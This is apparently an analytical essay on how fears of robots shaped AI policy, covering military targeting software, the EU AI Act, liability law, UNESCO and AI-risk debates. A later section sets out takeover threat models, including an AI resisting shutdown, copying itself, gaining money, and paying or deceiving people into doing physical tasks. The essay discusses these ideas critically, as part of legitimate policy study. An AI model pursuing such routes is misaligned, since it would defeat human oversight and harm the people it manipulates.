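Governments that use targeting software usually reply that a human still decides. Israel and America both say this of their systems, and King's research broadly supports them. This safeguard is only as good as the human's decision, and it may not be a binding rule. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials keep citing an American requirement for a human "in the loop" of autonomous weapons, when no such requirement exists. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Cooper's assurance that humans would always decide therefore described how his command worked, which a later commander could change.

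People can also make better decisions with the software than without it. An officer who has only a blurred photograph and an informer's word may make worse mistakes than one whose software has compared ten sources. The critics have shown how human approval can become a formality, but not how often it does. That would depend on how long officers have to decide, what information they can see, and whether anyone objects when they refuse.

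The second reply is that the laws of war already apply, whether or not a target came from a computer. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check that they are not aiming at civilians. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds because it belongs to a man does not appear to have done that.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that these laws govern human decisions and fit badly when a machine adapts to its surroundings in ways nobody intended, so he wants new rules that cover more than what individuals intend. His argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for software that recommends targets, because an officer still approves the strikes that the software recommends. A prosecutor would still have to show what that officer could have checked in the time available, and the word "feasible" gives officers a lot of latitude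 during a war. A rule requiring armies to record what the officer saw, and for how long, could make this easier to show. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not include that requirement if it covered only weapons.

Campaigners can also point out that they noticed the software early. In 2018, a year after Maven began, Suchman and two colleagues wrote an open letter supporting Google employees who wanted the company to leave the project. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control published the letter, and more than 1,000 academics signed it. They objected to Maven's part in drone killings, but they also warned that it was a short step from there to drones that kill without supervision. Google decided not to renew the contract.

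This episode is evidence that people who feared robots could also notice software. The warning about autonomous drones suggests that they sometimes found software easiest to oppose as an early stage of a killer robot. That fear was reasonable, but it leaves less to say about a program that never becomes a weapon and keeps producing lists for officers to approve.

In 2025 the Red Cross sent the UN Secretary-General a submission on military AI that covered autonomous weapons, software that helps commanders make decisions, and cyber operations. By then governments had a forum for discussing all three, which they did not have when the CCW talks began.

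### Wider talks on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. It covered all military uses of AI, including planning, intelligence and logistics. The United States presented its own political declaration there and published a revised version that November with other countries' support. The UN General Assembly took up the subject at the end of 2024.

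| Date | Step | What states agreed to | Time since the first CCW meeting in May 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First REAIM summit, The Hague | A general call for responsible use | 8 years 9 months |
| November 2023 | Revised US-led political declaration | Voluntary measures on oversight, testing and training | 9 years 6 months |
| September 2024 | Second REAIM summit, Seoul | A "Blueprint for Action", endorsed by 61 states | 10 years 4 months |
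| December 2024 | First General Assembly resolution on military AI | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 10 years 7 months |
| December 2025 | Second General Assembly resolution on military AI | Informal discussions in Geneva in 2026 | 11 years 7 months |
| February 2026 | Third REAIM summit, A Coruña | A further statement of principles, signed by 35 of the 85 states present | 11 years 9 months |

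None of these steps legally binds a state to change how it uses its software. The American declaration, which is voluntary, is the most specific. It counts decision-support systems as military AI and says that senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, whether or not they involve a weapon, and that states should train the people who use or approve these systems to guard against automation bias. The CCW's draft of December 2025 addressed that bias only in people using autonomous weapons, while the declaration had also covered people using decision-support systems two years earlier.

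The General Assembly's first resolution affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. Support for the summits was weaker. China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to military AI, both joined the call in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the blueprint in Seoul, and both countries declined to sign in A Coruña in 2026.

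The last column of the table is consistent with the idea that the focus on killer robots delayed talks on other military software. Diplomats discussed weapons for almost nine years before they held a summit on the rest of military AI. But May 2014 is an early date to count from, since Maven began only in 2017 and the language models in Drinkall's contracts came later still. Counting from Maven, the delay was about six years. Governments had also been discussing attacks on computer networks in separate UN talks on cyber security, so they did not put off that subject until the CCW finished.

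Policy work on autonomous weapons began before work on targeting software, but after more than twelve years the CCW had only a definition and instructions to draft an instrument that might not be binding. Targeting software has only voluntary principles, so rules for the weapons are not as far ahead as their earlier start suggests.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most direct argument over limits on military software in 2026 was between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic had let the Pentagon use Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop the two limits and said that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a human. The Pentagon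 replied that it had no plans for either use and that the law should set the limits, not a company.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The bombing of Iran began the next day, reportedly with Claude still in the targeting system. In March Anthropic filed two lawsuits challenging the government's decision. According to an unsigned report on Puresource News, the government later made an exception so that the National Security Agency could use one of the company's newer models.

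Anthropic's limit on weapons followed almost the same boundary as the CCW's definition. The company objected to a machine that would kill without a human decision, but accepted one that helped a human decide whom to kill. This gives some support to the view that full autonomy has become the point at which people expect to object, even at a company that makes only software. However, the company's reason was reliability, and its other limit concerned surveillance, which doesn't require a robot. So it had evidently thought about harm from AI without a body and chosen to accept decision support.

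The June memorandum turned the government's side of the argument into policy. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), agencies are to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, while keeping systems controllable and lines of responsibility clear. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their AI, which most observers took as a response to Anthropic. The memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. It also gave suppliers a strong reason not to set limits in their contracts, which had been one of the few ways anyone outside the armed forces could place binding limits on such software.

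## How robot ethics and robot law became AI ethics and AI law

Civilian work on the ethics of AI also focused on robots for a time. In early 2004, roboticists and humanities scholars met at Villa Nobel in Sanremo to found a field that the chair, the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio, called "roboethics". Veruggio and Operto (2010) recall in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* that the word was not yet in any encyclopedia or on Google. The European Union and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also worked on robots first, and within twenty years of the meeting both had adopted rules for AI of every kind.

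### Ethics for the people who make robots

EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, paid for a follow-up workshop in Genoa. More than 50 scientists and technologists contributed to the results, which Veruggio (2006) set out in *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*. They focused on the conduct of the people who design, make and use robots. They looked only ten years ahead and left aside whether robots might become conscious or deserve rights.

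The roadmap sorts robots into eight groups, including humanoids, factory machines, surgical robots, weapons and toys. None is for software alone, although intelligent homes and robots connected to the internet come close. The contributors had good reason to leave software out, because "computer ethics" was already an established field with its own principles on privacy, accuracy, ownership and access. Veruggio borrowed those principles for robot ethics, which was less developed at the time.

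Fiction influenced the project a little. Veruggio noted that the public was already asking whether robots could be dangerous for humankind, and that machines often rebel in European literature but not in Japanese mythology. His practical advice drew more on cars and aircraft. He wanted robots to have serial numbers and a "black box" to record what they do, and operators to be able to limit a robot's autonomy when they could not guarantee its behaviour.

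In September 2010 two British research councils brought together a group of engineers, lawyers, social scientists and artists to discuss robots. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprint the five rules they wrote, which in brief are:

1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law.
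3. Robots are products, and their makers should design them to be safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and nobody should use an illusion of emotions or intent to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group began with Asimov's Three Laws because they were so well known, but rejected them. A robot cannot know all the ways a person might come to harm. More importantly, Asimov's laws are rules for robots to follow, but the law should apply to the people who build and use robots.

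Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the academics were unanimous that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots. People are so eager to see themselves in machines that a company or government could present a robot as responsible for something its owners had done. On this view, the popular picture of robots was a problem because it helped people escape responsibility.

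Most of the rules apply to software if the noun is changed. The fourth was written with robot toys in mind, since a manufacturer could claim that a toy had needs that its owner must spend more money to meet. A companion chatbot that begs a lonely user not to cancel a subscription exploits the same weakness. The third rule is harder to apply to software. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, objected that safety depends on the task, and that a robot's exact task within a larger system may be hard to identify. This is even harder for a general-purpose AI model, because it has no single task.

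The robot ethicists' work reached people writing about AI in general. Boden and colleagues report that a 2015 paper on research priorities for AI, which Russell co-wrote, cited the British principles. According to Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017), the IEEE, the international engineers' association, set up a technical group on roboethics in 2004 and a larger initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. Raja Chatila, a roboticist, chaired the 2016 initiative and joined the European Commission's expert group on AI in 2018. Alan Winfield, who co-wrote the British principles, later led work on an IEEE transparency standard that covers chatbots as well as machines with bodies.

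### Whether a body makes a legal difference

American lawyers had a sharper version of the same argument, about whether robots need their own law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought they did. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), he defined a robot as a system that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on it. By this definition, a laptop with a camera is not a robot because it only provides information, and a remote-controlled car is not one because a person does the processing. Calo then named three qualities of robots that he thought would trouble the courts.

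Embodiment matters because American law let people sue when bad software physically injured someone, but otherwise protected the software industry from many lawsuits. Courts generally refused compensation for purely financial losses caused by faulty programs. Calo's example is that nobody would think of suing Microsoft because Word froze and lost a manuscript. In 1996 Congress also protected websites from liability for most of what their users post. These protections helped a young industry grow. A robot runs on code that may have many authors and that people can easily copy and change, but it can also physically injure someone, so Calo expected robots to disrupt this legal arrangement.

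**Emergence** is Calo's term for useful behaviour that nobody programmed in advance. He avoided "autonomy" because it suggests the machine has intentions. In most accident cases, a victim has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the injury. If a robot learns to do something that surprises everyone involved, there may be a victim but nobody the law can hold responsible.

Social valence means that people respond to robots as if they were alive. Calo cites a soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to "rescue" a damaged robot. Calo thought the law might eventually need a category for robots between person and object.

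He argued that together these qualities could force systematic changes in the law and might justify a new government agency. He did not base his argument on science fiction, and promised readers they would find no references to HAL or C-3PO.

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, replied within months in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He argued that technologies have no essential qualities, because what matters about a technology depends on how people use it. In 1991 people used the internet mostly for email and swapping files, so a list of its essential features from that year would have been badly out of date by 2015.

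Balkin then went through Calo's qualities. Physical injury stands out to lawyers, he argued, only because judges and legislators had already limited liability for the other kinds of harm that computers cause. Trading programs that destabilise the securities markets can be catastrophic without physically injuring anyone. Robots and software can both behave unpredictably. People also tend to treat both as persons, and Balkin thought that speech might matter more than movement in prompting this. His example was the film *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with an operating system.

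Balkin therefore wanted lawyers to consider robots and AI agents together. He thought the main problem in both cases was how to divide rights and duties among the humans involved when a machine creates something valuable or causes harm. He expected people to be opportunistic, claiming credit when their system invented something and calling its behaviour unforeseeable when it defamed someone.

Two examples show what the disagreement means for software. A warehouse robot drops a crate on a worker. A software agent asked to find a cheaper supplier orders 10,000 of the wrong part, and the firm goes bankrupt. Calo's argument applies in full to the crate, because code has caused a physical injury. His account leaves the bankruptcy, a financial loss, largely under the old, lenient rules. For Balkin, both cases raise the same question of how much the user, the developer and anyone else who worked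 on the system should each pay.

Calo described a projected human figure that talks to visitors and can order takeaway food on credit, and said it would be somewhat arbitrary to deny that it acts upon the world. A software agent that places orders online does much the same without the projection. His distinction between informing and acting could therefore bring such agents within robot law, while excluding a chatbot that only talks.

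Balkin forecast the technology better than Calo did. People now form attachments to chatbots without bodies, and the agents that most worry governments work through accounts and networks. But Calo's account of how courts and legislators treat harm has held up better, and the newest European law keeps the distinction he described between physical and financial damage. Neither thought that fiction had created the legal problem, but Balkin ended by warning that stories from the Golem to *The Terminator* had given lawyers strong notions of what robot law would be about. He told them not to confuse "the vividness of our imagination" with certainty.

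### The European Parliament and electronic persons

The European Parliament sided with Calo, at least in choosing robots as its subject. According to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, the committee set up a working group in 2015, which delivered a draft on 31 May 2016. The full Parliament adopted the *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017.

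The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics draws heavily on robot fiction. Its opening recital mentions Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robot. In a later recital, Parliament states that Asimov's laws apply to designers, producers and operators, since nobody can convert the laws into machine code, and a footnote lists all of them. Parliament asked the Commission, which drafts EU laws, to define "smart robots" by several characteristics, including "at least a minor physical support", which excludes anything that runs only as software.

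The rest of the resolution is more practical than its opening. Parliament asked for a register of advanced robots, a European agency for robotics and AI, and rules on who pays when a robot causes damage. It listed possible solutions for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last on the list was to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament suggested this for the long run and said that, for the present, a human must bear responsibility.

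Electronic personhood nevertheless got most of the attention. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the Commission against it. They argued that the idea overestimated what even the best robots could do and rested on a perception of robots distorted by science fiction. They also objected, as Bryson's group had in 2010, that if a robot could owe damages, its manufacturer might not have to pay them. Sharkey, who had helped start the campaign against killer robots, signed the letter.

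This is one of the few cases in which experts accused lawmakers, in writing and at the time, of letting fiction shape a legal proposal. The proposal went no further, and in October 2020 Parliament itself adopted liability recommendations based on the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

Although the resolution's definition of a robot required a body, several of its concerns also applied to software. One recital deals with algorithmic decisions by companies and public authorities, and calls for human control and verification. Another discusses machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude contracts, as a software agent might. Parliament also wanted people to be able to learn the reasons for any AI decision that substantially affects their lives.

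Within seven years of the robot ethicists' meeting, a parliament had used some of the wording of their British principles. The charter annexed to the resolution tells research funders to treat "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", and describes robots as products that need processes to ensure their safety and security. Both passages closely follow Boden and colleagues.

### From smart robots to the AI Act

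EUbusiness explained at the time that the Commission did not have to propose the law Parliament wanted, but had to give reasons if it refused. The Commission never proposed a general law on robots. Instead, it published a strategy on AI in April 2018, then appointed the expert group that Chatila joined, and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021.

The proposal reversed the 2017 definition, so that whether the law applied no longer depended on a system having a body. It described an AI system as *software* that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the final version refers to systems that can influence "physical or virtual environments".

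The Act still borrows its structure from the law on physical products. For decades the EU has regulated goods such as toys, lifts and machinery by setting basic safety requirements. The manufacturer checks that the product meets them, sometimes with an outside inspector, and then attaches a CE mark. The AI Act applies this method to "high-risk" systems, whose makers must manage risks, test their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, or because of what people use it for. The listed uses include sorting job applications, scoring borrowers, marking exams and assessing asylum claims, almost all of which need only software.

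A product-based approach works well when the maker knows what the product is for. The 2021 proposal classified systems by their intended purpose, and it contained no duties for general-purpose models, although OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020. Boddington's point about robots applies more strongly to these models, because nobody can certify a model for its purpose when its customers decide what the purpose is.

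EU governments noticed before ChatGPT came out that the draft AI Act did not address general-purpose systems. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, added an article on these systems, mainly to say that the Act would not apply to them merely because they could have a high-risk use. Under the French presidency in 2022, the Council moved towards placing duties on their makers. It agreed its position that December, a week after ChatGPT came out. Parliament added its own rules on what it called foundation models in June 2023. The Council and Parliament settled on a separate chapter for general-purpose models, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

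Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required makers of new general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Makers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the European Commission power, from 2 August 2026, to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

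Under the Act's original timetable, the duties for robots would start later, in August 2027, along with the other rules for AI in products such as machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone these rules further. Any priority that machines with bodies had gained from the earlier focus on robots was gone by the time the law took effect.

The table compares some of Parliament's requests in 2017 with what EU law later provided.

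| Request in 2017 | Later EU law |
|---|---|
| A register of advanced robots | A database of high-risk AI systems, which covers listed uses such as recruitment software but not AI that is high-risk only as part of a machine |
| A "black box" in advanced robots | Automatic logs for high-risk AI, with or without a body |
| Robots that people can identify as robots | A duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, including a chatbot |
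| An agency for robotics and AI | An AI Office within the Commission, which supervises general-purpose models |
| Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | No general scheme for robots or AI |
| A study of electronic personhood | No legal status for machines |

Several ideas from the earlier work on robots thus reappear in a law about software, though the register now leaves out most of the machines for which Parliament wanted it. These similarities are weak evidence that the drafters took the ideas from that work. Aircraft had black boxes long before Veruggio recommended them for robots, and a drafter could easily have thought of logs without reading him. The documents support a more modest link, since Parliament's 2020 recommendations on AI ethics and liability cite the 2017 resolution, and the Commission cited those recommendations when it proposed the Act. Chatila's seat on the expert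 group also shows that at least some people moved from one subject to the other.

There is less evidence that the focus on robots delayed policy on software. The committee worked on robots for about two years, time its members could have spent on software. But in April 2016, while the working group was still drafting, the same Parliament adopted data protection rules that restrict fully automated decisions about people. The Commission published its AI strategy fourteen months after the robot resolution and built its list of high-risk uses mostly from software. That list would probably have included more robots if the Commission had been preoccupied with them.

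The Commission left general-purpose models out of its draft AI Act because it regulated AI by purpose, as EU product law had long regulated goods such as toys and lifts. This explains the models' late addition better than the picture of rogue robots does, even though that addition is the best candidate for a delay the picture caused. Robot ethicists had also insisted that robots are products, which may have made the method seem natural for AI, but the drafters did not need them to think of it.

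### Who pays when software causes harm

Liability was Parliament's main concern in 2017, and there is a better case that the focus on robots helped here. The EU's 1985 product liability directive let people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. Parliament complained that victims had to prove the defect and its link to the damage, and that the directive did not suit machines that keep learning after they leave the factory.

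The EU replaced the directive in 2024. The new version expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release, which is close to what Calo meant by emergence. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it, provided the victim shows it is likely. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

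A problem that Parliament first described in terms of robots led to a rule for software in general. Parliament's 2017 request was probably not the only reason, since the old directive needed an overhaul once so many products contained software. But Parliament had put liability at the top of the agenda before most people had used a chatbot, and in 2020 it made recommendations on liability again, this time for AI of all kinds.

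A body still matters to which harms the new directive covers. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property, lost personal data and psychological harm that is a medical condition, but not for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination by themselves. It therefore covers the worker under the crate but not the firm that went bankrupt over the wrong parts. It also does not treat information as a product. Calo had pointed out that an American court refused to treat an encyclopedia of mushrooms as a product when it was wrong about which were poisonous. Lawyers could have the same argument about a chatbot that gives fatal medical advice, because the chatbot is software but the advice is information.

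In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion directive that would have made it easier to sue over harms such as discrimination by recruitment software. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by software but not physically injured must therefore rely mostly on national law and on the EU's rules about data and discrimination. This is the clearest gap in protection between AI with a body and AI without one. The picture of rogue robots did not create this gap, which follows from a very old legal preference for protecting bodies and property over money.

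### UNESCO's two texts

UNESCO relied on the same advisory body, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), for its work on robots and then on AI. British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics* explains that COMEST took up robots after an initiative from Pugwash, the scientists' movement against nuclear weapons, whose president is automatically a member of COMEST. Arms control therefore influenced this civilian project, and COMEST's own report covers armed robots as well as robots in hospitals and homes.

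COMEST set up its working group on robots in September 2015, the same year that the European Parliament set up its own, and finished its report two years later (COMEST, 2017). By then its members had observed that robotics was "increasingly based on artificial intelligence" (Gènéthique, *UNESCO's ethics commission publishes a report on robotics*), which made a study of AI the obvious next step.

That study, COMEST's *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, followed in 2019 and was republished in 2020. It states that it builds on earlier work on robots and the internet of things. The study focused mainly on culture, education, science and communication, which have little to do with machines that move. UNESCO's member states asked for a formal recommendation on AI in November 2019 and adopted it in November 2021.

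The documents in the UNESCO case are more explicit about the robot stage than those in the European case. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* (2020), a working paper for the experts who wrote the first draft, lists two major COMEST documents directly linked to AI, the robot report and the 2019 study. The 2019 study served as the technical basis for the member states' decision. The robot work gave UNESCO a commission with recent experience of the subject and a text to build on.

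Starting with robots may also have delayed UNESCO's recommendation on AI, but by no more than the two years that the first working group took. UNESCO's commission, COMEST, could in theory have begun with AI in 2015, though it might have chosen some other technology instead. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, two and a half years before UNESCO's recommendation. But UNESCO had to find wording that 193 countries would accept, and its General Conference meets only every other year. Once the 2019 study was ready, the recommendation passed at the next possible conference.

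The recommendation still shows traces of the earlier focus on robots. Member states agreed that AI systems should not have legal personality, and that responsibility must always lie with people or organisations, as the British group had insisted in 2010. They also called for guidelines on relations between humans and robots, with particular attention to children and older people. That passage lists chatbots between toy robots and companion robots.

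## How warnings about software-only AI met the robot picture

Scientists were warning about machines without bodies long before lawmakers took up robots. They feared a program that pursued the wrong goal too well, and most of them gave little thought to what the machine would look like. Newspapers often illustrated their warnings with pictures of the Terminator. The scientists then had to persuade the public both that the danger was real and that it was different from the one in the film.

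### From Wiener to Bostrom

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), published an essay in *Science* in 1960 about machines that learn. A program had recently learned to beat its own programmer at draughts. Wiener worried that a machine might finish acting before the people in charge understood what it was doing, so they needed to be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. He compared the problem to old stories about magic in which a wish comes true exactly as worded.

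In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously.

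In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked his readers to imagine a robot that plays chess. He argued that unless its designers were careful, it would resist being switched off, break into other computers, copy itself and gather resources, because all of these would help it win more games. He called it a robot, but software could do almost everything he feared without a body. In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued that an AI without a body could use an internet connection to pay or trick people into doing physical work for it.

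Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought these arguments to a wide audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field, and he listed hacking and manipulating people among the skills that could give it power.

### Why a dangerous system would not need a body

The organisation behind the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons has published the shortest version of the argument. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, it comes down to a superhuman AI with the wrong goals, which "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". With Omohundro's point about copying added, the argument has four premises:

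1. The system can reach networks, and much of the economy, from payments to power supply, runs on computers connected to them.
2. It can get money, for example by trading on financial markets.
3. It can pay, persuade or deceive people, who then carry out physical tasks for it.
4. It can copy itself, so switching off one computer would not stop it.

If all four are true, people would supply the hands, and many of them would not know whom they were working for.

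The main objection is that software still depends on the physical world, most of which people control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by philosophers led by Torben Swoboda, describes one version of this objection. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that an AI would need people to supply electricity, make computer chips and build data centres, so it would have as much reason to preserve humanity as people have to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. In their argument, only a fully automated economy would end this dependence, and such an economy is a long way off, so people could change course at many points before then.

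This objection affects some of the four premises more than others. Network access is already enough to cause serious harm. In 2021 the operator of a large American fuel pipeline shut it down for several days after criminals attacked the company's computers. But some equipment has no outside connection, and staff can often operate the rest by hand, so an attacker who can stop a system for a week may not be able to stop it permanently.

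Money is harder to get than the argument suggests. A clever trading program would compete against others like it. Banks check identities and freeze suspicious accounts, though human criminals get past them every day.

When a plan requires action in the physical world, persuading people slows it down most. Ordinary errands are easy to arrange online because companies routinely fill orders from customers they have never met. Unusual errands are riskier because people ask questions, make mistakes and sometimes call the police, and the risk grows with the number of helpers a plan needs.

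A model's files are easy to copy, but computers that can run the copy are scarce. The largest models run on specialised chips in data centres, where whoever pays for the electricity may notice an extra program. This obstacle shrinks as capable models become small enough to run on ordinary computers.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that such objections underestimate a superintelligence, which would probably find ways to get resources without human help. This reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system that is better than people at planning and persuasion will by definition tend to get past obstacles that people set up, but that doesn't show that anyone will build one. The objection that AI would depend on people also has a weakness, because a system that needs people has a reason to keep them alive and working but no reason to obey them.

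The physical world makes it harder for software to wipe out humanity and limits how fast and how widely software could act. It does much less to prevent theft, fraud or sabotage, none of which requires superintelligence.

### Whether people could just switch it off

Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, made a simpler objection in 2016 when he asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people who misuse AI.

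Experts disagree about whether AI can always be turned off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, 35% of whom agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. The size of this gap is uncertain because only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and most of the few safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

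Field also found that 63% of his respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, and Omohundro's chess robot is an example of it. The respondents who worried least tended to know the least about such ideas, perhaps because learning about them made people worry, or because worried people read more. Either way, many experts who rejected the warnings had apparently not encountered one of the main arguments for them.

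### How a film can discredit a warning

People can use ridicule to reject a warning without answering its argument. When someone warns that people could lose control of advanced software, a journalist or listener might compare the warning to *The Terminator*. The film is about a robot assassin who travels through time, so it is easy to mock, and people dismiss the warning along with it. This reasoning is poor because the film's absurdity doesn't show that people can control the software.

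People who gave such warnings believed this was happening to them. The Future of Life Institute's list criticises newspaper stories about the "rise of robots", which usually appear beside a picture of an evil-looking robot with a weapon. According to the list, these stories summarise what AI researchers do not worry about, because they combine the three misconceptions that the danger requires consciousness, malice or robots. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has a goal in the only sense that matters to the person it is chasing, whether or not it feels anything.

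The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that films in which robots come to hate humanity had "sort of damaged" work on AI risk. Yudkowsky had complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject.

The clearest case of dismissing fears of AI on physical grounds is a BBC article about the films. It quoted Edward Grefenstette, a Facebook AI researcher, on fears of an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI: "The reality is, that's not going to happen." The BBC's writer added that AI systems could play board games and recognise faces but were "a long way off being able to control a body". That limitation would be a good reason not to fear an android, but it does not apply to Skynet, which is software.

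### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted joke of this kind in 2015. He told an interviewer that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might become a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. Ng was talking about "the software we write", but Splinter ran the interview under the headline *The case against killer robots*.

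Ng later spoke of killer robots himself. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him telling a conference in San Francisco that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) has him making the Mars comparison about "evil AI killer robots". But in a Quora answer, reprinted as *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he made the same joke about "AI evil superintelligence". He seems to have treated robots and superintelligent software as interchangeable. When people do this, a film about robots can discredit a warning about software.

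Ng also argued that nobody could see a path from current programs to sentient ones, and that people losing their jobs to software was the more urgent problem. This argument is about timing and doesn't depend on robots. Many experts share it. Among Field's respondents, 42% agreed that AI able to outdo the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. The Future of Life Institute says that Ng does care about AI safety and that people who know only his line about Mars misjudge him.

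The joke implied more than the argument did, though. In a forum discussion titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), one commenter pointed out that working on overpopulation on Mars today would be absurd, so the comparison suggests that worrying about AI is absurd too. But someone who thinks a problem is decades away might still want a few people to study it.

### Little evidence that officials reasoned this way

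Ridicule could have delayed policy only if officials dismissed warnings about software because the warnings sounded like films. The best candidate for such an official is Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California with a graduate degree in AI. In *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, Obernolte (2023) contrasted the "evil robots with red laser eyes" of science fiction with real risks that were "far more abstract, but still equally concerning". He used versions of the line for at least eighteen months. In November 2024, when he was co-chair of the House of Representatives' task force on AI, he told the radio station WTOP that the average American would describe the worst danger of AI as something out of a Terminator film (*Road to Responsible AI*, 2024).

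Obernolte did connect the robots to what Congress should do. In Fox News' *Lawmakers, tech experts sound alarm over artificial intelligence's potential dangers*, he said that there would be no robot army and that regulation should focus on other harms. He wanted existing agencies to regulate AI, rather than new ones, which he associated with Europe. In a May 2023 Press Herald article, he ranked privacy and competition ahead of the "hypothetical" end of humanity. He rejected the robots and human extinction more or less together, which is some evidence that the ridicule mechanism operated in a legislature.

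In *Domination*, the writer Matthew Butterick quotes an unnamed congressman's line about evil robots and calls it a justification for light regulation. He objects that an AI trying to fight people would have no reason to build humanoid soldiers when simpler and cheaper methods were available, so it could still be a threat even if robot soldiers were ruled out.

But the harms Obernolte put first were privacy, monopolies and disinformation, all of which come from software. He used the robot picture to turn attention towards disembodied AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim about delay were true. He also did not stay opposed to safety rules. According to his office, he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which another supporter said would set uniform standards for transparency and safety.

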